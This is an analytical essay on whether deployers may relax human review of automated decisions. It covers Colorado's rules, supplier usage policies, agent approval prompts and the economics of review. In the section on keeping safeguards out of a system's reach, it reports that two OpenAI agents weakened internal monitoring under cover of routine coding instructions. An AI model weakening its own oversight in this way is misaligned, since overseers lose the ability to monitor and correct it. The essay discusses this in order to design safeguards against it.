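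The objection seems fair. An employer that completes a review on day 50 instead of day 45 has probably not committed an egregious violation, but it has still missed the deadline. Weiser's term also ends in January 2027, just after the law takes effect, and his successor may have other priorities.

### When review costs too much

Colorado lets the deployer make the first judgement about whether a second look at a rejection is "commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed factors for judging this in August, and Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) lists them:

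- the type of review required
- how serious the harm is and whether it can still be reversed
- how useful it would be to look at the primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

No single factor was to decide the result. Under the August draft, review was also the default if a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. An eviction would fit that description much better than a missed job interview.

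National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* lists harm, cost, technical feasibility and qualified staff among the factors in the rules Colorado adopted in November. A company that declines a review bears the burden of proof.

Suppose 300 rejected applicants ask for review after a large recruitment round, and each review takes 40 minutes. One trained person could just about finish those 200 hours of work within the 45 days. An employer with 2,000 staff would find it hard to show that it couldn't spare anyone. A shop with six staff would have a much better argument, but it is unlikely to get 300 requests.

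The factor about qualified reviewers is the easiest to abuse, because an employer that has trained nobody can truthfully say that nobody is available. The burden of proof should limit this, since the employer would presumably have to show that it tried to find someone. If the adopted rules kept the October draft's permission to use outside reviewers, the excuse would be even weaker.

An employer that can't afford a full review may still have to do a shorter one, because the duty applies "to the extent" that review is commercially reasonable. In the video interview example, watching a ten-minute recording takes little time and could reveal the fault the applicant complains about, so refusing to do at least that would be hard to justify.

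For now, nobody can test such a refusal, because the court order in xAI's lawsuit has put enforcement on hold.

### How suppliers have changed their terms

A supplier can change its requirements much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules on human review since 2023, and an employer that uses Claude to screen applicants would have had to check several times what the rules required of it.

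Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about employment, housing or eligibility for credit. Separately, it required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a professional in the field review the content before it went out. By 2025 the company had a broader set of requirements for high-risk uses, including employment. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that these applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to interactions between businesses.

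Hiring software was hard to classify under that wording. Applicants see only the rejection, not the ranking shown to the recruiter, so an employer could argue that the output never reached a consumer.

The current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, no longer contains that limit in its high-risk section. The requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, regardless of who sees the output. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but an employer that had relied on the 2025 wording might see this change as a new requirement. Employers had five weeks between the announcement and the effective date to find reviewers.

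Anthropic relaxed other requirements at the same time. Its 2025 policy required human review of automatically generated content for publication, and a disclosure that AI had produced it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that such content is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic therefore no longer requires a local news site, for example, to have an editor approve every automated football report.

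If the law permits, the new policy also waives review for four kinds of decision that are wholly favourable to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval doesn't count. An insurer can therefore let Claude approve a $1,000 claim in full without review, but a qualified person must review the decision if Claude recommends paying only $900.

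Job offers and interview invitations are not on that list. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a favourable decision for one applicant often means rejecting another. For example, if the software fills all ten interview slots, it has in effect rejected everyone else.

OpenAI changed the wording of its human review requirement in October 2026. A copy of its policies from November 2025 bars automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The current version refers to high-stakes "actions", which it defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests.

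The new word matters for AI agents because an agent can do harm without making a decision about anyone. For example, if an agent enters the wrong income on a woman's benefit renewal and submits it, she could lose the benefit. Under the old wording, the agent's user could argue that the benefits office made the decision, but the new definition covers the submission itself.

Anthropic is still stricter about who can do the review, and requires a licence where the law does, but OpenAI's rule covers more steps. The table shows how the two policies seem to apply to some ordinary cases.

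| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer's software pays a claim in full | No review, if the law permits | Review |
| The software pays part of the claim | Review by a qualified person | Review |
| Hiring software rejects everyone without a required licence, by a fixed rule | No review, if the model exercises no judgement about the applicant | Review |
| Hiring software ranks applicants and the employer rejects the lowest | Review by a qualified person | Review |
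| An agent submits somebody's benefit renewal | Probably outside the high-risk list | Review |

An insurer that switches from Claude to an OpenAI model may need to hire people to review payments that nobody had to review before. It could instead ask OpenAI for an exception. OpenAI can grant these case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved use.

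Anthropic has separate rules for machines that could injure people, such as vehicles and factory robots. If the machine acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to observe and stop it at any time. The machine must also go into a safe state if it loses its connection, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force. These requirements don't apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the machine carries them out. A factory can therefore choose between having a person review commands (in the loop) and having a person supervise the machine under the extra rules (on the loop).

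### What a supplier can enforce

Suppliers enforce their terms by monitoring how customers use their models and restricting access. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began looking for violations with automated and manual methods. Customers can appeal if OpenAI withdraws their access.

The previous version of Anthropic's policy provided for penalties if the company learned of a violation. As Rijo points out, the company can now act if it suspects one. It has also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use.

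A supplier may be able to suspect that an employer skipped human review, but not confirm it. If an employer sends 5,000 CVs to a model, the supplier can in principle see the CVs and the ranking that came back. It can't see whether a recruiter then opened any of them, whether that recruiter was trained, or whether anyone looked before the employer's mail server sent the rejections. The supplier might notice that the same program requested 4,900 rejection letters a few seconds after it got the ranking, but those letters could still be held in a queue until a recruiter has gone through them.

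An honest employer should therefore keep evidence of its reviews for its supplier too. The records that help in Colorado would probably do.

*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the British law firm Marks & Clerk, asks how Anthropic's safety teams will act on the terms in practice, and whether a contract is enough without government enforcement. The firm also warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be held responsible for what its users do. The terms help a rejected applicant even less, because the applicant has no contract with the supplier and usually can't find out which model ranked the application.

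### A customer that wanted the limits removed

Most customers who dislike a supplier's limits can accept them or go elsewhere, but the US defence department tried to make Anthropic drop two of its limits.

Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The weapons ban in effect requires a person to take part in the use of force. In early 2026 the department demanded the freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who had the power to rule out these uses.

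Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, according to the *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The statute behind the designation, 10 USC 3252, lets the department exclude a supplier from certain contracts.

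Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

The department reasonably argued that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army uses lawful tools. But a supplier is also free to decide what it sells, and Anthropic knew more than the department did about how often the model made mistakes. The department's power as a buyer made the case unusual, since a staffing firm that wanted Anthropic to drop its review requirement for hiring couldn't threaten the company's business with everyone else.

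Both suppliers now have written procedures for governments. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI must review and approve any use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Its customers in these fields must preserve human judgement and accountability in high-stakes decisions, including those about the use of force, and may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Under both policies the supplier still decides, but a government that dislikes the decision can do more than switch suppliers.

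### What the deployer can arrange for itself

Under Article 26(3) of the AI Act, deployers are free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures. In practice, a deployer can choose who does the work and how, but it must still ensure the work is done, follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people.

If a provider's instructions require a person to listen to every interview with bad audio, the employer could give this work to one full-time listener, divide it among its recruiters or pay an agency. It could have the interviews checked daily or in one batch before the hiring manager sees the scores. But it couldn't check only one in ten of them just because the month was busy.

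An employer's freedom here depends on how precise the instructions are. If they only call for "appropriate human review", the employer can decide nearly everything itself, but it will have to defend those decisions. An employer that wants predictable staffing costs should read the instructions before buying the software.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

Individual users have the most freedom with AI agents, because many agents let them turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, for example, its coding agent Claude Code asks by default before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something. The user can approve a single command or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. Another mode accepts all file edits automatically. A user can also turn off the prompts generally by starting the program with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

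An administrator can take some of these choices away from users. Claude Code supports managed settings, which an organisation installs on its computers and users can't override. These settings can disable the mode that skips approval prompts and block particular commands. A bank could therefore let its programmers approve edits in bulk but prevent everyone from running the agent without prompts. The administrator can also approve harmless commands in advance, so that nobody has to click for them.

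In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto" mode, in which a separate classifier model checks actions before the agent carries them out, so the user no longer has to approve each one. This is a different kind of relaxation because it replaces the human check with an automated one. It wouldn't satisfy a law or contract that requires human review.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting for when it asks for approval and another for what it can access. A user can turn off the approval prompts but keep the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where by default it can't write outside the project folder or use the internet. If the agent tries to delete a file outside that folder, the sandbox should stop it even if no one is watching. A user can also turn off both protections.

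Browsing agents tend to have more prompts that users can't turn off, probably because their mistakes involve other people's websites and the user's money. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, was designed to ask before consequential steps such as a purchase. The user had to watch it work on some tasks, such as sending email, and it was supposed to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI built these limits into the product rather than offering them as settings. They are still less reliable than a lock in the software, because the model often has to identify a step as consequential before it asks.

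Answering the prompts also doesn't ensure that a user has followed OpenAI's rules. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers ChatGPT agent, prohibits automated decisions without human involvement in sensitive areas such as law enforcement and migration. An agent working through a list of visa applications might ask its user for approval only before sending each letter. The user would then approve the letters but would have to open the applications separately to review the decisions.

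## The case for a requirement nobody can switch off

People who can relax a review requirement usually save time or money by doing so. An insurer needs fewer reviewers, a public agency gets through its backlog, and a programmer no longer has to answer approval prompts. Supporters of non-waivable requirements think these are the wrong people to decide, and want legislators to decide for everyone.

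The view has plenty of political support in Europe. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is a resolution about software that does a manager's work, such as setting shifts, evaluating staff or dismissing them. Parliament's summary calls for "continuous, meaningful and effective human oversight at all times over all decisions" that such software makes or supports. According to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*, 451 members voted for the resolution and 45 against, with 153 abstentions. But the resolution is not binding, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed a call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right.

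Labour advocates now hope for the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission planned to propose in December 2026. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that the act should guarantee independent human review in ordinary jobs, because the Platform Work Directive covers only platform workers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, has pressed Colorado for stricter rules together with the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the children's group Fairplay. They sent comments to the state in July 2026 and again on 26 October, when EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams also testified at the public hearing. According to EPIC, she warned that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Many of the changes the groups want would remove ways for deployers to avoid the rules.

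### The deployer saves money and somebody else pays

Suppose an online lender's software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year, and a person checks every refusal. (All the figures are invented.) Each check takes 12 minutes and costs $8 in wages, so the lender spends $80,000 a year. The reviewers find and reverse 100 mistaken refusals. Each reversal earns the lender $300 in profit and spares the applicant a $2,000 loss from borrowing at a worse rate or going without.

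If the lender drops review, it saves $80,000 in wages and loses $30,000 in profit, so it gains $50,000. Applicants lose $200,000. Review was worth $150,000 a year overall, yet the lender has a good reason to stop it. The applicants can hardly punish the lender by taking their business elsewhere, because it has already turned them away.

An organisation doesn't need a profit motive to behave like this. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and produce debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS writes that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Recipients suffered for the mistakes. Robodebt is an awkward example for supporters of firm requirements, though, because staff were formally responsible for review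 throughout.

EPIC, CFA and Fairplay apply similar reasoning in their July submission, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), to the 60 days Colorado gives a business to fix a violation. A company that wrongly denies somebody a job or a flat has probably given it to someone else by then, so it can no longer fix the violation. The groups want the attorney general to offer this chance rarely, and they want the provision to expire.

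They also want the people affected, not the deployer, to decide what counts as an "adverse outcome", which triggers the right to human review. They are right that a lender shouldn't define the harm it has to answer for. But a lender can't plan its staffing around what each applicant will perceive as adverse, so an objective definition written by the state seems better than either side's.

The Parliament's resolution concludes that workers' consent should not make automated decisions about them lawful, because consent is very unlikely to be free when the employer has so much more power. This argument is convincing for a warehouse worker whose employer hands out a consent form. It is weaker for a borrower who can choose among ten lenders, and the GDPR does let borrowers consent to automated decisions.

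Instead of requiring review, the law could make the lender compensate applicants it wrongly refuses. If more than 25 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants each won $2,000, the lender would lose more by dropping review than it saved, and would keep its reviewers without being told to. But to win, applicants would have to know that software was involved and prove that it was wrong, and in Colorado they can't sue under the new law. The case for requiring review in advance is stronger where compensation is harder to win.

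The argument also doesn't apply when the person who saves the time is the only one harmed, such as a programmer who turns off approval prompts on a private project and loses an afternoon's work.

### Stopping careless firms from undercutting careful ones

So far the lender has cared only about profit. Now suppose two such lenders, A and B, where the owners of each would give up $60,000 a year to treat applicants properly. Review costs each lender a net $50,000, so without competition both would keep it.

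But borrowers compare interest rates, and they can't see how carefully a lender treats the people it refuses. Suppose a lender that drops review passes the whole $50,000 on to customers in lower rates, and this wins it business worth $80,000 in profit from a rival that still has reviewers. The table shows how each lender's yearly profit changes.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
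| **A keeps review** | No change | A loses $80,000, B gains $80,000 |
| **A drops review** | A gains $80,000, B loses $80,000 | No change |

By dropping review, A gains $80,000 if B keeps it and avoids losing $80,000 if B drops it. Both amounts are more than the $60,000 A's owners would give up for the applicants' sake, so A drops review whatever B does. B's owners face the same choice and drop it too.

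Neither lender then makes more profit than it did at the start. Their customers pay $100,000 less in interest, while wrongly refused applicants lose $400,000. A law that made both lenders keep their reviewers would give the owners what they originally wanted.

The Parliament's resolution mentions this concern only briefly, when it calls for a "level playing field" for companies that use AI to manage people. Trade unions make the point more forcefully, though about working conditions in general. Esther Lynch, the head of the European Trade Union Confederation, said Europe can never win a race to the bottom, according to *Συνδικάτα*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

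The example shows that the two lenders need a common rule, but not that the rule should be human review. A law that required both to spend $80,000 a year on testing and improving their software would prevent undercutting just as well, and might prevent more mistakes. The EDPS itself warns in its checklist that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should fix the system before using it.

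Review is the right common rule only if the reviewers catch enough mistakes. Each correction is worth $2,300 to the applicant and the lender together, so the reviewers must make at least 35 corrections a year to justify their $80,000 cost. If they made only 20, the law would still prevent undercutting, but it would force both lenders to waste money.

A common rule is also a bigger burden for small firms, relative to their size. A small lender with 500 refusals a year needs only about 100 hours of checking, but it still has to train somebody, arrange holiday cover and keep records. According to the Parliament's resolution, 64 percent of small and medium-sized businesses in the EU see regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. A fixed rule can therefore protect a large careful firm from competition by small careful firms as well as by careless ones, and it does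 nothing about competitors outside the law's reach.

### What an inspector can check

A law that binds both lenders helps only if somebody notices when one of them cheats. Suppose an inspector is responsible for 2,000 lenders, and a person has to confirm every refusal before it goes out. The inspector can ask every lender for the same log and look for refusals that nobody confirmed in time.

If each lender may decide when review is worthwhile, one might check only loans above $5,000, another only scores close to the cut-off, and a third only complaints. The inspector then has to judge 2,000 sets of reasons, and each lender knows its own business better than the inspector does. Employment has far more deployers. Social Europe cites an October survey in which 42 percent of the EU's smaller and mid-sized companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management.

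EPIC and its allies want Colorado to hold every sector to the same high standard, because special treatment for some industries would create loopholes and confusion. The European Commission's Roxana Mînzatu defended binding rules for similar reasons in October 2026. *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*, a press release from the European Parliament's centre-left S&D Group, quotes her as saying that guidance can be useful, but "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality".

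Most of what an inspector can check quickly is not what makes review good. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* proposed exempting a decision from the law if a person reviews the tool's output and exercises independent judgement, even if that person usually agrees with the tool. The Chamber wanted the test to be whether reviewers have the practical ability and authority to override the tool, and suggested that businesses could prove this with documented procedures, override functions and training programmes. An inspector could quickly check for all three, but the Polish job centres also had an override function, and some of their managers forbade advisers to use it.

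EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked Colorado to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" at the end doesn't exempt a decision. Colorado's adopted rules largely follow that request by calling for evidence of what the manager did. This is a better test of review, but inspectors have to examine individual decisions to apply it, so it lacks much of the convenience of a uniform rule.

It was also hard to write. According to Seyfarth, the department offered two standards in its August draft for deciding when a tool's influence is more than trivial, and asked the public to choose. It received more than sixty comments and issued a revised framework in October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), then changed the presumption again before adopting it. The law isn't fully uniform either. It generally exempts healthcare organisations that federal privacy law covers, and the department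 says it doesn't apply to state and local governments. An applicant refused by a county benefits office therefore has no right to human review under the law, though one refused by a bank may have it.

Business groups object to uniform rules. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, asked Colorado not to impose the same deadlines on all sectors and types of decision. It warned that too much mandatory human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good automated tools reduce. This is a fair worry if ten reviewers at one lender apply ten different standards. It is a weaker objection to an applicant's right to have a person review a refusal, because consistency doesn't help someone whom the software misjudges the same way every time.

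Even the European Data Protection Supervisor, which takes human oversight seriously, writes that no single model suits every case and that lower-risk uses may justify lighter methods. Forbidding deployers to opt out makes the requirement easier to enforce, which is a good reason to do it, but a reviewer need not spend as long on a $200 loan as on a mortgage.

### A right to have a person consider the case

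All of these arguments depend on the lender's software making mistakes for reviewers to correct. Some supporters of human review think applicants would have a right to it even if the software made none.

Lawyers sometimes call Article 22 of the GDPR the "Kafka provision", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) says the article was originally meant to ensure that nobody is treated as a mere object. In October 2026, the S&D Group similarly said that workers must not become "mere objects of automated decision-making".

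*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes this idea more precise. A model's rule describes how people with similar data have tended to behave, and any one applicant may be different. So before applying the rule to someone, the decision-maker should rule out that this person is an exception. The more harm the decision could do, the more care the decision-maker should take.

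Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan because she has had three jobs in two years, and most applicants with that record repay late. She changed jobs because two of her employers closed. The paper's argument implies that somebody should consider that before refusing her, even if the refusal turns out to be correct. She has a right to consideration, not to the loan, and more accurate software doesn't remove that right.

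One objection is that a language model could read a loan applicant's explanation and weigh it as well as a loan officer would. Supporters must answer that consideration counts only if it comes from a person, perhaps because only a person can recognise the applicant as an equal and answer to her for the decision. This is a moral conviction, so measuring error rates could not confirm or refute it. Someone who doesn't share it will probably see human review as just one way to correct mistakes.

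Those who share it disagree about how much review it demands. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for a genuine human in the loop for all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being, including decisions about credit, healthcare and jobs. But a right to consideration doesn't require anyone to review every case. The state doesn't violate a defendant's right to a lawyer if the defendant knows about the right and chooses to go without one. Similarly, a lender can respect its applicants by giving a real hearing to everyone who asks for one.

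Checking all 10,000 refusals at 12 minutes each takes the lender 2,000 staff hours a year. If it reviews refusals only on request and 300 applicants ask, giving each a full hour takes 300 hours. The dignity argument arguably favours review on request, because an hour with somebody who listens is closer to real consideration than a quick check the applicant never hears about.

Many laws already work like this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that 12 of 19 policies on solely automated decisions gave people a right to human intervention, commonly after the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the UK has moved further in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act, which permits most solely automated decisions by default but lets people obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies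 to decisions that use especially sensitive personal data.

The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the stricter default for everyone. In a February 2026 opinion on proposed changes to the GDPR, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, argued for keeping Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. A prohibition also protects people who never complain, while a right to review helps only those who know that software made the decision and feel able to object. A lender that relies on requests therefore has to tell applicants clearly what happened and how to ask for a review.

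For some decisions, even a good request procedure may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) recommends that states reserve for humans any tasks that would risk violating dignity if machines did them. *Normative Challenges* suggests looking for these among decisions whose criteria nobody can explain to the person affected and decisions about goods essential for a decent life. Outside such cases, the dignity argument supports a right that no contract can remove and that each person can choose whether to use.

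### Keeping the safeguard out of the system's reach

An AI agent that can change settings may be able to change the ones meant to restrain it. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, addresses a similar risk. It says that, where appropriate, high-risk systems should have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to the human operator.

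On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An approval step would be equally vulnerable if an agent could edit the file that turns it on.

This is a good reason to keep the agent away from the controls, but a weaker reason to keep everyone else away. A bank could store its approval settings in an account that only two administrators can use, so that the agent couldn't change them but the administrators could still relax them for harmless tasks. The recital concerns what the system can override and doesn't address what the bank may decide.

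The two questions do overlap when an agent works with an employee's login, because the agent may be able to change whatever that employee can. If every programmer at the bank is allowed to turn off approval prompts, every programmer's agent might be able to as well. The bank should therefore remove this permission from anyone whose login an agent uses, which in a software team could soon be nearly everyone. The argument matters much less for the program that scores video interviews. It produces a number and has no access to the employer's settings, so only a person can switch the review off.

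## The case for matching review to risk and cost

Business associations, AI companies that let users choose how much an agent does alone, and many deployers think deployers should be able to adjust how much human review they provide. People who hold this view can agree that human review works, but they argue that it works better when staff spend their time on the cases that need it.

### Attention is limited

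The invented lender in the previous section refuses 10,000 applications a year and pays $8 for each check. Its reviewers reverse 100 mistaken refusals, and each reversal is worth $300 to the lender and $2,000 to the applicant. In this section, the lender's software also gives each refusal a confidence score, and most of the mistakes are among the refusals with the lowest scores.

| Software's confidence | Refusals | Mistakes reversed | Cost of review | Net value to lender and applicants | Net value to lender alone |
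|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 60 | $8,000 | $130,000 | $10,000 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 30 | $24,000 | $45,000 | −$15,000 |
| High | 6,000 | 10 | $48,000 | −$25,000 | −$45,000 |

If the lender reviews the first two groups and skips the third, review is worth $175,000 a year overall, $25,000 more than if it reviews everything. It could also keep all its reviewers and have them spend half an hour instead of 12 minutes on each of those 4,000 refusals, which would probably turn up more mistakes. But the ten applicants whom the software wrongly refused with high confidence lose $20,000 between them, and nobody looks at their files unless they complain.

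In July 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, made a similar argument to Colorado. In *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), it warned that a broad reading of the new law could cover shift assignments and schedule changes. Each would then require notice and a right to human review, just as a dismissal would. Employers would have less time for the people they had dismissed. CCIA asked the state to limit the duty to decisions with a "meaningful and lasting impact" on the person.

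This is a sensible limit, but the law already had a similar one. Mondaq lists routine operational decisions among the statute's exclusions. Few workers would demand a formal review of a moved shift, so the notices would probably cost employers more than the reviews.

### Delay also harms people

If a person must approve every decision before it takes effect, everyone has to wait, including the people the software judged correctly. Suppose a benefits office takes ten days to confirm 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. The other 980 households wait ten days for money they are entitled to. The office could avoid most of this harm by paying at once and holding only refusals for review, much as Anthropic's policy allows.

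The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, gave Colorado the example of credit at a shop counter. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), it said that the customer expects an answer in seconds and that one application may go to several lenders at once. None of them can hold the sale open for the 45 days a review may take. The customer may already have bought the goods on worse terms by the time a reviewer finds that she deserved a better offer.

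The example is a convincing argument against requiring a person to approve store credit in advance, but a much weaker one against review on request, because the customer still gets her answer in seconds. A lender that finds a mistake three weeks later can still correct its records or improve her terms. AFSA itself preferred something close to review on request. Many of its members already let customers ask for "reconsideration" of a credit decision, and it wanted Colorado to accept that process instead of requiring a new one.

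### Firms with few decisions

Some review costs stay the same however few cases there are. One AFSA member estimated that complying with the rules for adverse employment decisions alone would cost over $200,000 and take four to six months of work. It expected only ten to fifteen covered decisions a year, so the first year would cost at least $13,000 per decision.

That is one company's internal estimate for compliance in general, not only reviewers, and much of the cost presumably wouldn't recur. A company with ten to fifteen such decisions a year could also make them without the software and would then have none of these duties.

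The argument is stronger for a small firm that gets 400 applications for one job and needs software to get through them. A bank can borrow a trained reviewer from another department, while the small firm may have one person who does all the hiring. CCIA asked for guidance on what review is commercially reasonable for firms of different sizes and decision volumes. The later drafts took a deployer's size into account, but a firm with twelve staff can't tell from such a general factor whether it has done enough.

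### Reviewers can add mistakes

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can make the results worse. Suppose the software gets 970 of 1,000 decisions right. If the reviewer corrects half of the 30 mistakes but also overrides 4 percent of the correct decisions, or about 39, the number of mistakes rises from 30 to about 54.

At that catch rate, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 15 of the 970 correct decisions, or about 1.5 percent. If the software improves until it gets 990 right, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent, so a reviewer who performs as well as before may start to add more errors than they remove.

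Counting mistakes this way treats them as equally bad, which they often aren't. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a refusal might give someone a loan they can't repay, while one who misses a mistake might leave a family without a flat. A firm might reasonably accept several wrong overrides to avoid one missed mistake like that.

AFSA was particularly worried about discrimination. A lender can run a model on thousands of past applications, measure whether it disadvantages some groups, and apply the corrected version to everyone. AFSA argued that reviewers who depart from a tested model bring back unstructured discretion, which US fair-lending law has long treated as a source of unequal treatment. This is a real risk if reviewers needn't explain themselves, but a lender can require written reasons and analyse overrides by group. Testing across groups also won't catch errors in individual files,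 such as a debt that belongs to someone else.

AFSA also rightly objected to a provision in the August draft suggesting that a full reversal indicates meaningful review. A reviewer can reverse a correct refusal through carelessness, or confirm it after spending a careful hour on the file.

### What the associations asked Colorado for

The associations most often asked for more time. AFSA said a review function needs qualified reviewers, training, access to the original evidence, and a way to track and document requests. It called this "a complex operational capability" that nobody could responsibly create in weeks, and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, asked in *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational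 Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) for enforcement to start on 1 January 2028.

In its September letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained of "operationally infeasible requirements." Business groups pressed the attorney general again at the October hearing, citing the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

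Colorado adopted the rules on 19 November and kept the 1 January date, which left 43 days. The complaint about having just weeks to prepare is only partly fair. The statute had called since May for trained reviewers with authority to change a decision, so a lender could have started recruiting and training them then. But it couldn't yet know details such as which tools the reviewers would be allowed to use.

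The other big dispute was over scope. SIFMA wanted companies to be able to refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if they had clearly told the applicant which criteria led to the denial. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, objected that the October draft's presumption of influence depended on whether the decision matched the tool's output. A competent reviewer and an accurate tool will usually agree, so the presumption applied most often when both were doing their jobs well. He also thought it would discourage companies from paying for human review at all.

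The accounts of the adopted rules by National Law Review, Staney and Barnes & Thornburg show what became of the main requests.

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days to acknowledge a review request and 45 to complete it | SIFMA | Met, starting with the August draft |
| Let notices under federal credit law also satisfy Colorado's | AFSA, SIFMA | Met, if the notice also contains what Colorado requires |
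| Consider the cost and feasibility of review | AFSA | Met, but a company that declines a review must prove its case |
| Remove the condition that the decision matched the output | Chamber | Removed, but the presumption stayed and now covers more decisions |
| Don't count software that sorts cases for human review | SIFMA | Mostly refused, since software that filters or narrows what the decision-maker considers can count |
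| Allow refusal of review for high-volume denials | SIFMA | Not met as asked, since disclosing the criteria is no substitute for specific evidence that review is unreasonable |
| Leave out loan servicing and debt collection | AFSA, SIFMA | Refused, and the rules expressly include both |
| Postpone the duties or their enforcement | AFSA, SIFMA, Chamber | Refused, although the xAI lawsuit has delayed enforcement |

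The associations did better on how a review works than on which decisions it covers.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

A deployer that doesn't review every case needs a way to choose which ones to review. The usual methods differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the risks beforehand.

With *risk tiers*, the deployer or a legislator sorts decisions by type before any case arrives. A lender might require two reviewers for a mortgage refusal, one for a car loan and none for a small overdraft. This is easy to explain and inspect, but it assumes that the type of decision predicts how much harm a mistake would do. A moved shift is trivial for most workers but could lead to a single parent losing their job. Tiers also work poorly for decisions made in stages. CCIA gives the example of a risk score calculated on day 1 that contributes to an employment decision on day 30. If the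 score is in the lowest tier, somebody has to examine it again when the employment decision is made.

With a *confidence threshold*, the software acts alone when its confidence score is high enough and passes the other cases to a person. Two such thresholds produce the three groups in the lender's table. This design assumes that the score is lower when the software is wrong. That is often true of borderline cases, but not when the information is faulty in a way the software can't detect. In the video interview example, the scoring program processes a garbled transcript as ordinary text, and may rate the applicant's answer as poor with high confidence.

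A lender also cannot easily test whether the confidence figures for its refusals are accurate. It learns which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid, unless it lends to a few of them as an experiment.

*Exception handling* uses automated checks to look for specific problems, however confident the software is. The employer could measure the sound quality of each interview and send every poor recording to the hiring manager. A lender could flag any application where the stated income doesn't match the payslip. Claude Code's auto mode is similar, but uses a second model as the checker. Fixed checks work well for problems that someone has foreseen, such as bad audio, but can't catch a fault that nobody has discovered. A second model might notice an unforeseen problem, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

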